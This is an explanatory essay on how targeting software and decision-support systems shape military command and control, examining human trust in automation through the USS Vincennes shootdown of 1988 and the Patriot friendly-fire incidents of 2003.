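# Human judgement and algorithmic authority in wartime command: how trust is established and how control is kept or lost

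## What command and control means, and where an algorithm enters it

Armed forces now use software that sifts intelligence, picks out possible targets and suggests which weapon to use against them. A human commander usually keeps the formal power to order the strike. Suppose the software marks a building as a missile store, and the commander has eight minutes before the missiles may be moved. The commander has not seen most of the images and intercepts behind that mark, and could not go through them in time. He or she can strike, spend some of the minutes on a check, or refuse. A good choice depends partly on the quality of the software. It also depends on command and control (C2), which means arranging people, machines and time so that the commander can judge at all.

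The US Department of Defense defines C2 as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Legislators in Washington can find that definition in a two-page briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). (The Service is the research staff of the US Congress.) Its analysts describe C2 as, at bottom, the way the department makes operational decisions, and they break it into five variables:

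- *Who* has the authority to order an operation. In the US system the army, navy and air force raise and train units, while separate combatant commands decide what those units do and give them their orders.
- *How* the commander learns what is happening and sends orders out: the sensors, the computers that turn their data into something readable, and the radio and satellite links.
- *What* forces the commander directs.
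- *When* they act.
- *Where* they act.

### The two variables that Congress watches

Congress has mostly focused on the who and the how of command and control. It takes up the what, when and where case by case, for instance the what for nuclear and special operations forces, or the when for nuclear and cyber operations that demand a quick response. Most questions of timing are tactical, such as when an aircraft should be over its target, and often fall to operational commanders. Geography comes up in debates about national strategy.

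Another, simpler reason, which the analysts do not give, is probably that authority and technology are the variables Congress has tools to change. It sets authority in statute and funds technology through individual budget lines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on military operations explains that Title 10 of the US Code runs the chain of command from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders.

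The usual assumption is that the systems for sending and carrying out orders serve the person with the authority to give them. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications cites estimates that 204 separate ground, space and airborne systems support the President's authority to order their use. A better satellite link in that network changes how fast the President's order travels without changing who has the authority to give it.

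A targeting algorithm appears in the budget as equipment, next to the radios. But choosing which of ten thousand buildings deserves a commander's attention used to be the job of an identifiable person in the chain of command, perhaps an intelligence officer. Once software does that job, part of the decision moves to whoever chose the training data and set the threshold for an alert, quite possibly an engineer at a contractor. This happens without a new statute or an order transferring authority, so a legislature that looks to the law for who decides and to the budget for how decisions are carried out can miss the change entirely.

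This worry is older than machine learning. In *Command and Control*, a 1993 textbook for military officers, Snyder based his course on the assumption that commanders make all the key decisions, but admitted this was "getting more difficult to sustain". New communications were drawing in other staffs and decision makers, some of them outside the normal command structure. These outsiders were still people, and a commander could telephone them and argue.

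### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The American plan for C2 in the 2020s deliberately gives an algorithm the role an officer used to hold. Defence officials argued that future wars might require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the existing process took days to study the situation and issue commands. Each service had also built its own tactical network, and an army network could not exchange data with a navy or air force one. The remedy was a concept called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). Hoehn (2022), in a report for Congress of the same name, presents it as part of a once-in-a-generation modernisation.

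As the Congressional Research Service describes it, sensors from every service would feed a single network. Algorithms would identify targets in the data, and software would recommend the best weapon for each, such as a missile, a cyber attack or an electronic attack. The motive was partly defensive, because Chinese and Russian strategists both plan to paralyse an enemy's C2 rather than destroy its forces one by one. An attacker who knocks out one key sensor gains little if the network has many others.

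The department explained the idea by comparing it to Uber, the ride-hailing company. The rider and driver use separate apps, and Uber's algorithm matches them by distance, travel time, number of passengers and other variables, then gives the driver directions. The comparison explains the logistics well, but it deals rather poorly with what makes targeting hard. An Uber rider asks for the car, so nobody has to infer from a photograph that there is a rider at that address. A mistaken strike kills people rather than wasting a few minutes, as a mistaken pickup does. Uber can also count on mobile and Wi-Fi networks staying up, while an army has to expect an enemy to jam its links.

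Sceptics raised that last point, along with doubts about cost and technical maturity. They also asked two questions that engineers cannot settle. Who would have the authority to decide across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, given that commanders have traditionally received their authority one domain at a time? And how much human involvement would remain if the system has to make decisions in real time, and is it right to reduce it? The two questions are connected, because unclear authority makes it easier to leave decisions to the software. If an aircraft's radar finds the target and a ship has the best missile, but no one person has clear authority over both, the software that pairs them is the only part of the system that covers the whole match.

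The programme has changed considerably since the primer was published in November 2022. In 2023 the department added allied countries to the concept and renamed it CJADC2, with the new C standing for "combined". *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites a senior Air Force official who said that people now largely regard the idea behind the original slogan, connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful. The report also found that the services and commands were building their own systems mostly in isolation, and that the department had no framework for telling which of them contributed to the concept or how much progress it had made. GAO made three recommendations, all of which were still open in February 2026.

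According to GAO's summary of the department's briefing documents, CJADC2 was up to that point not a programme of record, meaning one with a set budget, schedule and performance targets. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software built by Palantir, a programme of record. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that his memo made decision-making with AI the cornerstone of the CJADC2 strategy. The budget line for this kind of command software was about $103 million in the plans for fiscal 2025 and $240 million for 2026, and the request for 2027 exceeds $2 billion, according to budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026).

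So the concept has survived mainly as a software purchase, and the sceptics' question about human involvement has become more pressing. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that using a platform to collect information and propose targets for people to review is "fundamentally different" from having staff do the targeting on the platform itself. The official thought the new status could in theory open the way from the first to the second.

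The department's strategy documents still present AI as support for personnel, with military leaders responsible for decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's June 2026 briefing *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This stated policy does not contradict Feinberg's memo, because leaders can remain responsible for decisions they no longer make.

### Command, control and the decision cycle

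Command and control are different, and software affects them differently. The notes to *MCDP 6* (1996), the U.S. Marine Corps' current doctrine on the subject, reproduce an older official definition of command as the authority a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". This authority carries responsibility, including for the troops' health and morale. The matching definition described control more crudely, as "physical or psychological pressures" to make people respond as directed.

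Snyder preferred to understand control as feedback, in which the commander learns how things are going, compares that with what he or she wanted, and makes corrections. This idea comes from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded. The Marine authors cite Wiener for the same idea.

*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) uses a heated room to explain the difference between command and control. Command is deciding that the room should be at 20 degrees. When a thermometer reads 17, a mechanism compares that reading with the target and turns on the heater, which is control. In a military operation, command covers the intent (including how much risk is acceptable), people's roles and the rules they work under, while control covers monitoring, assessment and adjustment.

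Software is well suited to control. Authority, intent and responsibility are harder to hand over, since nobody can court-martial a program or ask it what it intended. The room example also shows a problem that matters for targeting. If the occupants want comfort instead of 20 degrees, no sensor can measure it directly. Alberts and Hayes list the alternatives, which are to combine several physical readings, watch whether people sweat or their teeth chatter, or ask them. An army has the same problem with an "enemy missile store", which no sensor can detect as such. Software receives data on shapes, heat, vehicle tracks and phone calls, and somebody has to decide which combination will count as a missile store. That decision is part of command, even though it looks like a technical setting in the control system, because it determines what the force will treat as an enemy.

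Alberts and Hayes would put less weight on the commander. They write that C2 "is not about 'who'; it is about 'what'", and treat it as a set of functions that a group might carry out with no single person in charge, or that might emerge from how the group works together. That is a reasonable way to think about a relief operation in which several governments and charities have to cooperate, but it suits a lethal strike badly. If the intent behind a strike emerged from an engineer's threshold, an analyst's shortcut and a default setting, nobody could afterwards explain the decision or answer for it. The Congressional Research Service's insistence on who is in command is the better guide for strikes, though it looks old-fashioned beside Alberts and Hayes's theory.

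The standard picture of how commanders decide comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. In his four-step cycle, a commander observes the situation, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. Boyd's followers conclude that a side that consistently completes the cycle faster than its opponent leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists. The argument for JADC2 applies this lesson to military procurement.

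Targeting software mostly enters at "orient", one step before the "decide" step that people tend to picture a machine taking over. Snyder distinguishes *information decisions*, about what is happening, from *operational decisions*, about what to do. The information decision always comes first, though commanders often do not notice making it. "That building is a missile store" is an information decision. Once a commander has accepted it, and the rules permit strikes on missile stores, little remains to decide.

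Snyder also proposed a rough measure for C2 systems. Uncertainty about an event falls as time passes, so that for a given system elapsed time multiplied by remaining uncertainty stays about constant:

$$t \times u \approx k$$

The smaller $k$ is, the better the system. A system that gives the same information after five minutes instead of an hour has cut $k$ to a twelfth. This fairly describes what buyers of targeting software want. But $u$ has to be the *real* uncertainty. A clean display with one label on each building can make a commander feel less uncertain without reducing the real uncertainty, and the two look the same to the commander.

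### One target through the kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps of finding, assessing, approving and striking a target. At nearly every step, software can select, rank, omit or phrase information on its way to the commander. In this version of the earlier example, the missile store is in an invented district of 10,000 buildings, 20 of which actually hold missiles.

1. **Search.** Staff, or a scheduling program, choose where the drones and satellites look. A building that nobody photographs cannot become a target. Nor can anyone use the recent photograph that would have cleared a building, if no one took it. This is omission, and it leaves no trace on the screen.
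2. **Detection.** A program scores every building and selects those above a threshold. Say it catches 90 per cent of real stores and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings. It will flag 18 real stores and about 100 harmless buildings, so a flag is right about 15 per cent of the time. The supplier can still truthfully advertise a program that classifies 99 per cent of buildings correctly.
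3. **Identification.** Software attaches other records to the flagged building: phone intercepts, vehicle tracks, an entry in a database of known sites. If the entry is years old and the display leaves out the date, the commander sees a confirmation where there is only a memory.
4. **Ranking.** A small staff cannot study 118 candidates, so the software puts them in order. Whatever sits at the bottom gets no human attention, and whatever sits at the top begins with an air of importance.
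5. **Weapon matching.** The program proposes a weapon and a time and estimates the damage nearby. Perhaps it offers three options, and "wait an hour and look again" is not one of them.
6. **Approval.** The commander reads a summary. "Missile store, confidence 0.87" and "long building, two lorries outside, resembles known stores" could describe identical evidence. The shorter phrase sounds as if somebody had checked. (The 0.87 may also be a raw score from the detection program, which is no probability at all unless someone has tested it against real cases.)
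7. **Assessment.** After the strike, software compares images and records the building as destroyed. This would be accurate even if the building had been a bakery. The log now shows one more success, and the next commander has one more reason to believe the system.

Such a program is formally called a *decision-support system*. It informs or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. The person here is *in the loop*, because nothing happens without his or her approval. Someone *on the loop* can stop an action under way but need not approve it, and with people *out of the loop*, nobody approves or stops it. These labels describe who can approve or stop an action, but not what that person knows. In the invented case, software has shaped five steps before the commander reads anything. *Algorithmic authority* is the standing a machine's output has when people act on it without checking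 the grounds for it themselves. The output acquires that authority here if the commander approves without looking into those grounds.

In *Command and Control for War and Peace*, a 1992 introduction for general readers, Coakley asked them to imagine a general whose radar screens go blank and whose radios fall silent in the middle of a war. The general would easily notice this older kind of failure. A bad entry at step 3 is harder to notice because the commander's screen still works and the wrong building on it looks exactly like the right ones. Coakley also warned that C2 technology can be useless or worse if its designers ignore the limits of the people who will use it.

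### Trust and reliance

Psychologists had studied how pilots and plant operators work with automated equipment for decades before armies bought targeting software, and their vocabulary applies well to that software. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help achieve their goal under uncertainty and risk. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which may be to follow the system's output, check it or reject it.

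Trust and reliance often differ. An officer who distrusts a system may still follow it because forty more targets are in the queue, and one who trusts it may still check every result because the rules require it. An approval rate of 95 per cent therefore measures reliance. By itself it is weak evidence of trust, and it does not show whether the officers were right.

Trust should be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in the conditions where it is being used. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows real differences in the system's ability. A detector might work well over open desert and badly over a crowded town. An officer who trusted it moderately in both places might be about right on average, but would trust it too little in the desert and too much in the town, where mistakes kill more people.

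They also name three sources of trust: what the system has done so far, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. Commanders will often have little besides the track record to go on, since the system's workings may be secret or too complicated to follow. In the invented district, that track record came from step 7.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish three ways the use of automation goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much. *Disuse* is neglecting it or switching it off, which operators commonly do after too many false alarms. *Abuse*, which discussions of "human error" tend to overlook, is automating a task without regard for how this affects the person who has to work with the result, and it is committed by managers and designers. By these definitions, an officer who approves bad targets with little scrutiny at four in the morning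 may be misusing the system, and the headquarters that gave one officer forty targets an hour has abused it.

Two narrower terms describe the errors of the person at the screen. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from a person, even when the advice is right. How often people agree with the machine is not enough to establish either error. In the invented district, where about 85 per cent of the flags are false, an officer who rejects most of them may be right every time. Evidence of automation bias requires cases where the machine was wrong and the person could have known, while evidence of algorithm aversion requires a comparison with how people respond to the same advice from a human source.

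### Three tests of control

To tell whether a commander's approval was his or her own judgement, we can ask whether the commander had time, independent information and a real power to refuse.

The time that matters is the time left after the commander has read the recommendation. Eight minutes is plenty if the operator of a drone overhead can answer a question in one minute, but almost nothing if the call takes seven. Volume matters as much as urgency. An officer with forty targets in an hour has ninety seconds for each, even if none of them is about to move. Snyder warned that the commander who has to carry out the action gets too little time unless headquarters deliberately share out what is available. A fast machine does not necessarily give the commander more time to think, because the minutes it saves can be used for more targets instead.

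Information is independent if it would probably have looked different had the machine been wrong. A second screen that draws on the same database does not meet this test. Suppose a wrong target gets past any one reviewer one time in ten. Three reviewers with separate sources will all miss it about one time in a thousand. If all three read the same outdated entry, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure stays near one in ten. This is a *shared error*, a single mistake that passes several checks because they all rely on the same information.

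The integration that JADC2 promised also removes a manual check on the data. GAO describes analysts in today's operations centres who turn from one display to another and retype data by hand, and rightly counts this "swivel chair" method as slow. But a person who copies from two systems has a chance to see that they disagree. By September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Whether anyone still sees the disagreements between those systems depends on the software's design, and speed figures do not measure it.

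The power to refuse exists on paper nearly everywhere, but in practice it depends on what refusing demands of the officer. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior who counts strikes, refusing is much harder than approving, even though the law allows both. A refusal also has to stop the strike. If it merely sends the target to the next officer in the queue, the first officer has only the power to abstain.

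A person can pass all three tests and still follow the machine out of habit, so passing them does not guarantee good judgement. But a commander who has no time, nothing to check the machine's output against, or no way to refuse it cannot be controlling the machine at that moment, whatever the procedure calls the role.

Some decisions will probably always leave too little time for human review. If a missile will reach a ship in under a minute, waiting for a second opinion would mean losing the ship. In such cases, it makes sense to examine the decisions made earlier. Alberts and Hayes argue that C2 sets the bounds within which people act and leaves the specific actions open. Armies already accept something similar between humans under mission command, the doctrine that a commander states the intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A captain who switches a defensive system to automatic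 cannot review each shot, but does decide to use it in particular waters with particular settings. The tests then apply to that decision, and to the people who chose the settings months before: whether they had time to try the system in similar conditions, whether they had test results from someone other than the supplier, and whether they could have said it was not ready.

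## Two air-defence failures: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Armed forces have shared lethal decisions with computers for longest in air defence, because an incoming missile leaves a crew so little time. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's computers correctly recorded it climbing. In March and April 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after their computers had reported incoming missiles. The two cases are near opposites, since the *Vincennes* crew acted against correct data and the Patriot crews acted on false reports. But the captain of *Vincennes* was not looking at the display that showed the correct data, and the Patriot crews had very little to check their computers against.

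### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The fullest account of the Vincennes case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. He could compare the crew's memories with magnetic tapes from Aegis, the combat system that combines the ship's sensor data and guides its missiles. The tapes gave every aircraft's position, speed and altitude second by second. Their one serious gap was that his analysts could not recover what the captain and his two senior advisers had called up on their own consoles. Fogarty was also a naval officer judging a naval crew, and he found nobody culpable.

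*Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats, having opened fire at 06:43 GMT, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, 27 minutes late, with about 290 people on board. The airliner was bound for Dubai and stayed inside its civil air corridor, which led almost straight to the ship. At 06:50 one of the ship's guns jammed, and it turned so hard to bring the other to bear that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the room from which officers run a battle. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and the air force.

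The first error was in identifying the aircraft. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The main Aegis computers held only one code for Flight 655 throughout, Mode III 6760, which the Bandar Abbas control tower had assigned. At about 06:50, however, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate readout. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice net.

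The separate readout accepted replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand. Fogarty found that the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on the screen, but the readout still accepted replies from around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have supplied the code. Nobody has established which aircraft it was, and the code did not appear again.

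By the end of that minute an operator had typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screens shared by the captain and his staff. One officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Captain Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The second error concerned altitude, and here the tapes and the crew contradict each other directly.

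| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What the crew did, reported or later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Three operators remembered hearing of an F-4 or F-14 at about take-off |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Air-defence officer tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching |
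| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | One operator remembered the aircraft starting to descend by this point |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Air-defence officer remembered continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | First missile leaves; three operators remembered altitudes between 6,000 and 8,000 |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

Captain Rogers heard correct altitudes over the voice net until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the commanders up to date on air contacts, began to report that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the net was free and ended up shouting. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on to him as fact. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had known about the approaching aircraft for about three minutes and forty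 seconds and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The adviser had a small readout on his console that would have shown the true altitude, but he never looked at it. He told the investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. His trust was certainly misplaced, but this is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because he did not weigh the computer's altitude against his colleague's and reject it.

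### How a climbing aircraft came to "descend"

Fogarty could not trace the false reports to the equipment, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure what is happening may reject data that does not fit and misperceive other data so that it fits. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was coming to attack. Under this theory, he unconsciously misread the aircraft's climb as a dive because he expected an attacker to dive.

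The investigation also contains a more mundane explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his readout. An operator who had last heard "eleven thousand feet" and then heard "eleven", "ten" and "nine" could easily think the aircraft was losing a thousand feet a mile. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, and the matching numbers make a mix-up at least as plausible as an unconscious distortion. It would also explain why several people made the same mistake. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that three others in the room had supported the coordinator but might not have reached their view independently. If they had all heard him on the same net, their agreement did not corroborate his report.

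The two explanations have different remedies. Scenario fulfilment is a reason to study stress and choose crews carefully, and Fogarty recommended research on both. A mix-up of unlabelled numbers has a much simpler remedy, such as a rule that whoever reads out a number also says what it measures. Fogarty noted that operators knew the standard procedures for speaking on the net but did not always use them, and that the net was so crowded that it was hard to pass information.

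The track numbers that the computers gave each aircraft may have caused further confusion. *Vincennes* first reported Flight 655 to other ships as 4474, but the number then changed to 4131. At 06:52 a fire-control operator on *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds and got the data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Fogarty concluded that the data link had never given two aircraft the same number at the same time.

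His finding rules out one computer fault, but someone could still have looked up the old number and got the wrong aircraft's details. The ship's message afterwards gave the target's speed as 445 knots. The tapes show Flight 655 at no more than about 385 knots and the other aircraft at almost exactly 445. The speed match could be a coincidence. The message also gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, which does not match the other aircraft's altitude when the operator looked up the number. One supervisor remembered the same altitude, and Fogarty traced that figure to the airliner itself, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

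### The case against the displays

The design of the ship's displays considerably complicates the view, held by many people, that the machine worked well and the crew panicked. The best support for that view is Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis computers alone.

The four large screens could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, along with a label of up to 24 characters typed in by an operator, such as the crew's mistaken "F-14". They could not show altitude in real time, which was the measurement that counted against that label. Altitude appeared on the small readouts as one number among others, so a person had to remember the previous reading to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers did not normally use his small readout, because he considered his operators better at reading it.

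The equipment also contributed to the false identification. Someone mistakenly left the readout set to receive replies from the airfield, but the design let a reply from there appear next to a symbol that had moved elsewhere. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but both he and Fogarty recommended changing the design. Fogarty wanted altitude shown on the large screens and a way of making the readout follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted a plain indication of "ascending" or "descending". *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes *Vincennes* as one of four cases, argues that flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software help to cause such accidents, and the case fits that theory fairly well.

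The displays only partly excuse the error. Operators read the aircraft's altitude correctly from their consoles when they broadcast warnings to it, giving 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, stressed that the air-defence adviser needed only a glance to check it. But the adviser was directing air defence for the whole force as well as the ship, while also describing both battles to headquarters by radio. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to this seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer filled the old post, which removed what Crist called a "double check". The medical advisers thought that the coordinator had taken a leading role because he considered the officer in that post a weak leader.

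The senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that any one piece of information would have been decisive, since an attacker at 13,000 feet could still have hit the ship and no sensor had ruled out an F-14.

Crowe's argument has some force, but most of the other evidence was no better for distinguishing a fighter from an airliner, since either could take off from Bandar Abbas and fly towards the ship. The unanswered warnings were also weak evidence. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, busy with take-off and two sets of air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. He recommended including the aircraft's transponder code in warnings. An operator on USS *Sides*, a frigate 18 miles away, had included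 one at 06:53.

The captain of *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for him. Recent experience aboard *Vincennes* was also misleading. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to Gulf traffic in general. Controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. But a crew that relied on those challenges would expect a silent aircraft to be military.

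Rogers had told headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back at that point because his sensors had not picked up a fighter's radar. Headquarters had agreed to the engagement and told him to warn the aircraft first. The admiral there had no usable live data link, so he could not check the reports from *Vincennes*. His approval brought a second senior officer into the decision but added no new information about the aircraft.

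### Aircraft that Patriot reported as missiles

Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A battery's radar detects an object and its computer decides what the object is. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station then displays the computer's conclusions as icons. This design is sensible for a crew with only seconds to decide, but operators see the classification first and must take another step to see the reasons for it.

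The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's part in the invasion of Iraq. The batteries' main task was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

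In March a Patriot computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Given that classification, the rules permitted the battery to fire in self-defence, and it did, killing the aircraft's two crew members. Nobody died in a second incident. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16 fighter, and the pilot, relying on that signal, mistook the battery's radar for an enemy's and attacked it.

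The third incident, in April, started with an attempt to give people more control. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Batteries therefore left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

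Then a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

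By the three tests in the previous section, the director had a real power to refuse, because launchers on standby could not fire. But the director did not know that this order was the decision to fire. Commanders had made a switch that already had another purpose serve as the human approval step, so an officer could approve a launch while intending only to prepare for that decision.

Hawley's later account also affects which remedy might have worked. In it, the computer reported a missile in empty sky rather than mistaking the F/A-18 for one, so better recognition of aircraft would have helped only if the software had noticed the real aircraft nearby and held fire. The Defense Science Board wrote that the system had classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Hawley himself had described it that way ten years earlier. If that was what happened, better recognition of aircraft might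 have saved the pilot.

### Two mistakes in eleven shots

American batteries carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board calculated that there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, and thought the batteries had possibly observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Real targets were even rarer here than among the 10,000 buildings in the previous section, so a very low error rate was enough to make two of the 11 engagements mistakes.

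Other systems should have caught the errors. The military IFF mode meant to identify friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", which did not surprise the Board because exercises had shown the same weakness many times. Batteries also lacked a reliable common picture from other radars. A Patriot unit could be "very much alone", and its link to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

This isolation makes it harder to say whether the crews trusted the machine too much. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, certainly thought so, and complained of an "absolute trust in automation". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the Army had got there. Its team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*,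 sets out the results. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

Hawley traces the problem to the designers, who automated the functions they could and left the rest to the operators without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Parasuraman and Riley call this abuse of automation. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses. Success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the problem worse. It convinced the Army that the system worked, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, and the Patriot community learned to value "trusting the system without question".

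Training did little to correct this. In a 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). According to Hawley, crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

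The evidence for this chain of causes is good on training but weaker on trust, because nobody had measured the crews' trust before the war or counted how often they had doubted the computer and been right. Hawley also had a stake in this explanation. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army against its reliance on the automatic mode, and a technical specialist on the later inquiry told him that the paper had "predicted everything". His warning was impressive, but its success gave him a strong incentive to find the cause he had predicted.

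Automation bias, as defined in the previous section, also requires that the person could have known better. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand unjustified, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The public evidence that the operator could have known better is even weaker in the Tornado case. An operator who saw a missile on the screen and got no friendly reply from the aircraft would have needed a reason to hesitate, and the Army had not supplied one. "Blind trust" probably describes the Army better than the people in the control station.

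### Supervising a weapon that fires by itself

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything approaching at that height was a target, and a false shot mattered little compared with losing a city. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. The Army changed this guidance after 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

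That left crews to monitor the system, a job Vane described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can do this well even with good training. Attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and operators who rarely control a system by hand are slower to notice a fault and take over. They must also understand the software well enough to recognise an unusual mistake. Automation can therefore increase the need for training, though armies tend to hope it will reduce it.

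Patriot's automatic mode also gave supervisors few ways to intervene. It was close to all or nothing, so an operator could not, for instance, tell it to hold fire only on doubtful tracks. The official requirement for "positive human control" helped little because nobody had clearly defined it. Hawley writes that developers and users could claim to meet it with little more than someone present at the control station. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

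The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved in Patriot's decisions, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. It also asked for safe corridors through which friendly aircraft could return. The corridors have the advantage that staff can plan them the day before, so nobody has to be alert at the critical second. More involvement during the engagement is harder to get right, as the launchers on standby had shown. Standby added an approval step, but the software and display stayed the same, and nobody made sure that the director understood what the order would do.

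Increasing human control can also put people at risk. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval. Hawley judged that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. He does not oppose automation, and thinks a heavy missile attack would overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every target. In such an attack, an operator who trusts the system too little could fail to protect the people the battery is defending.

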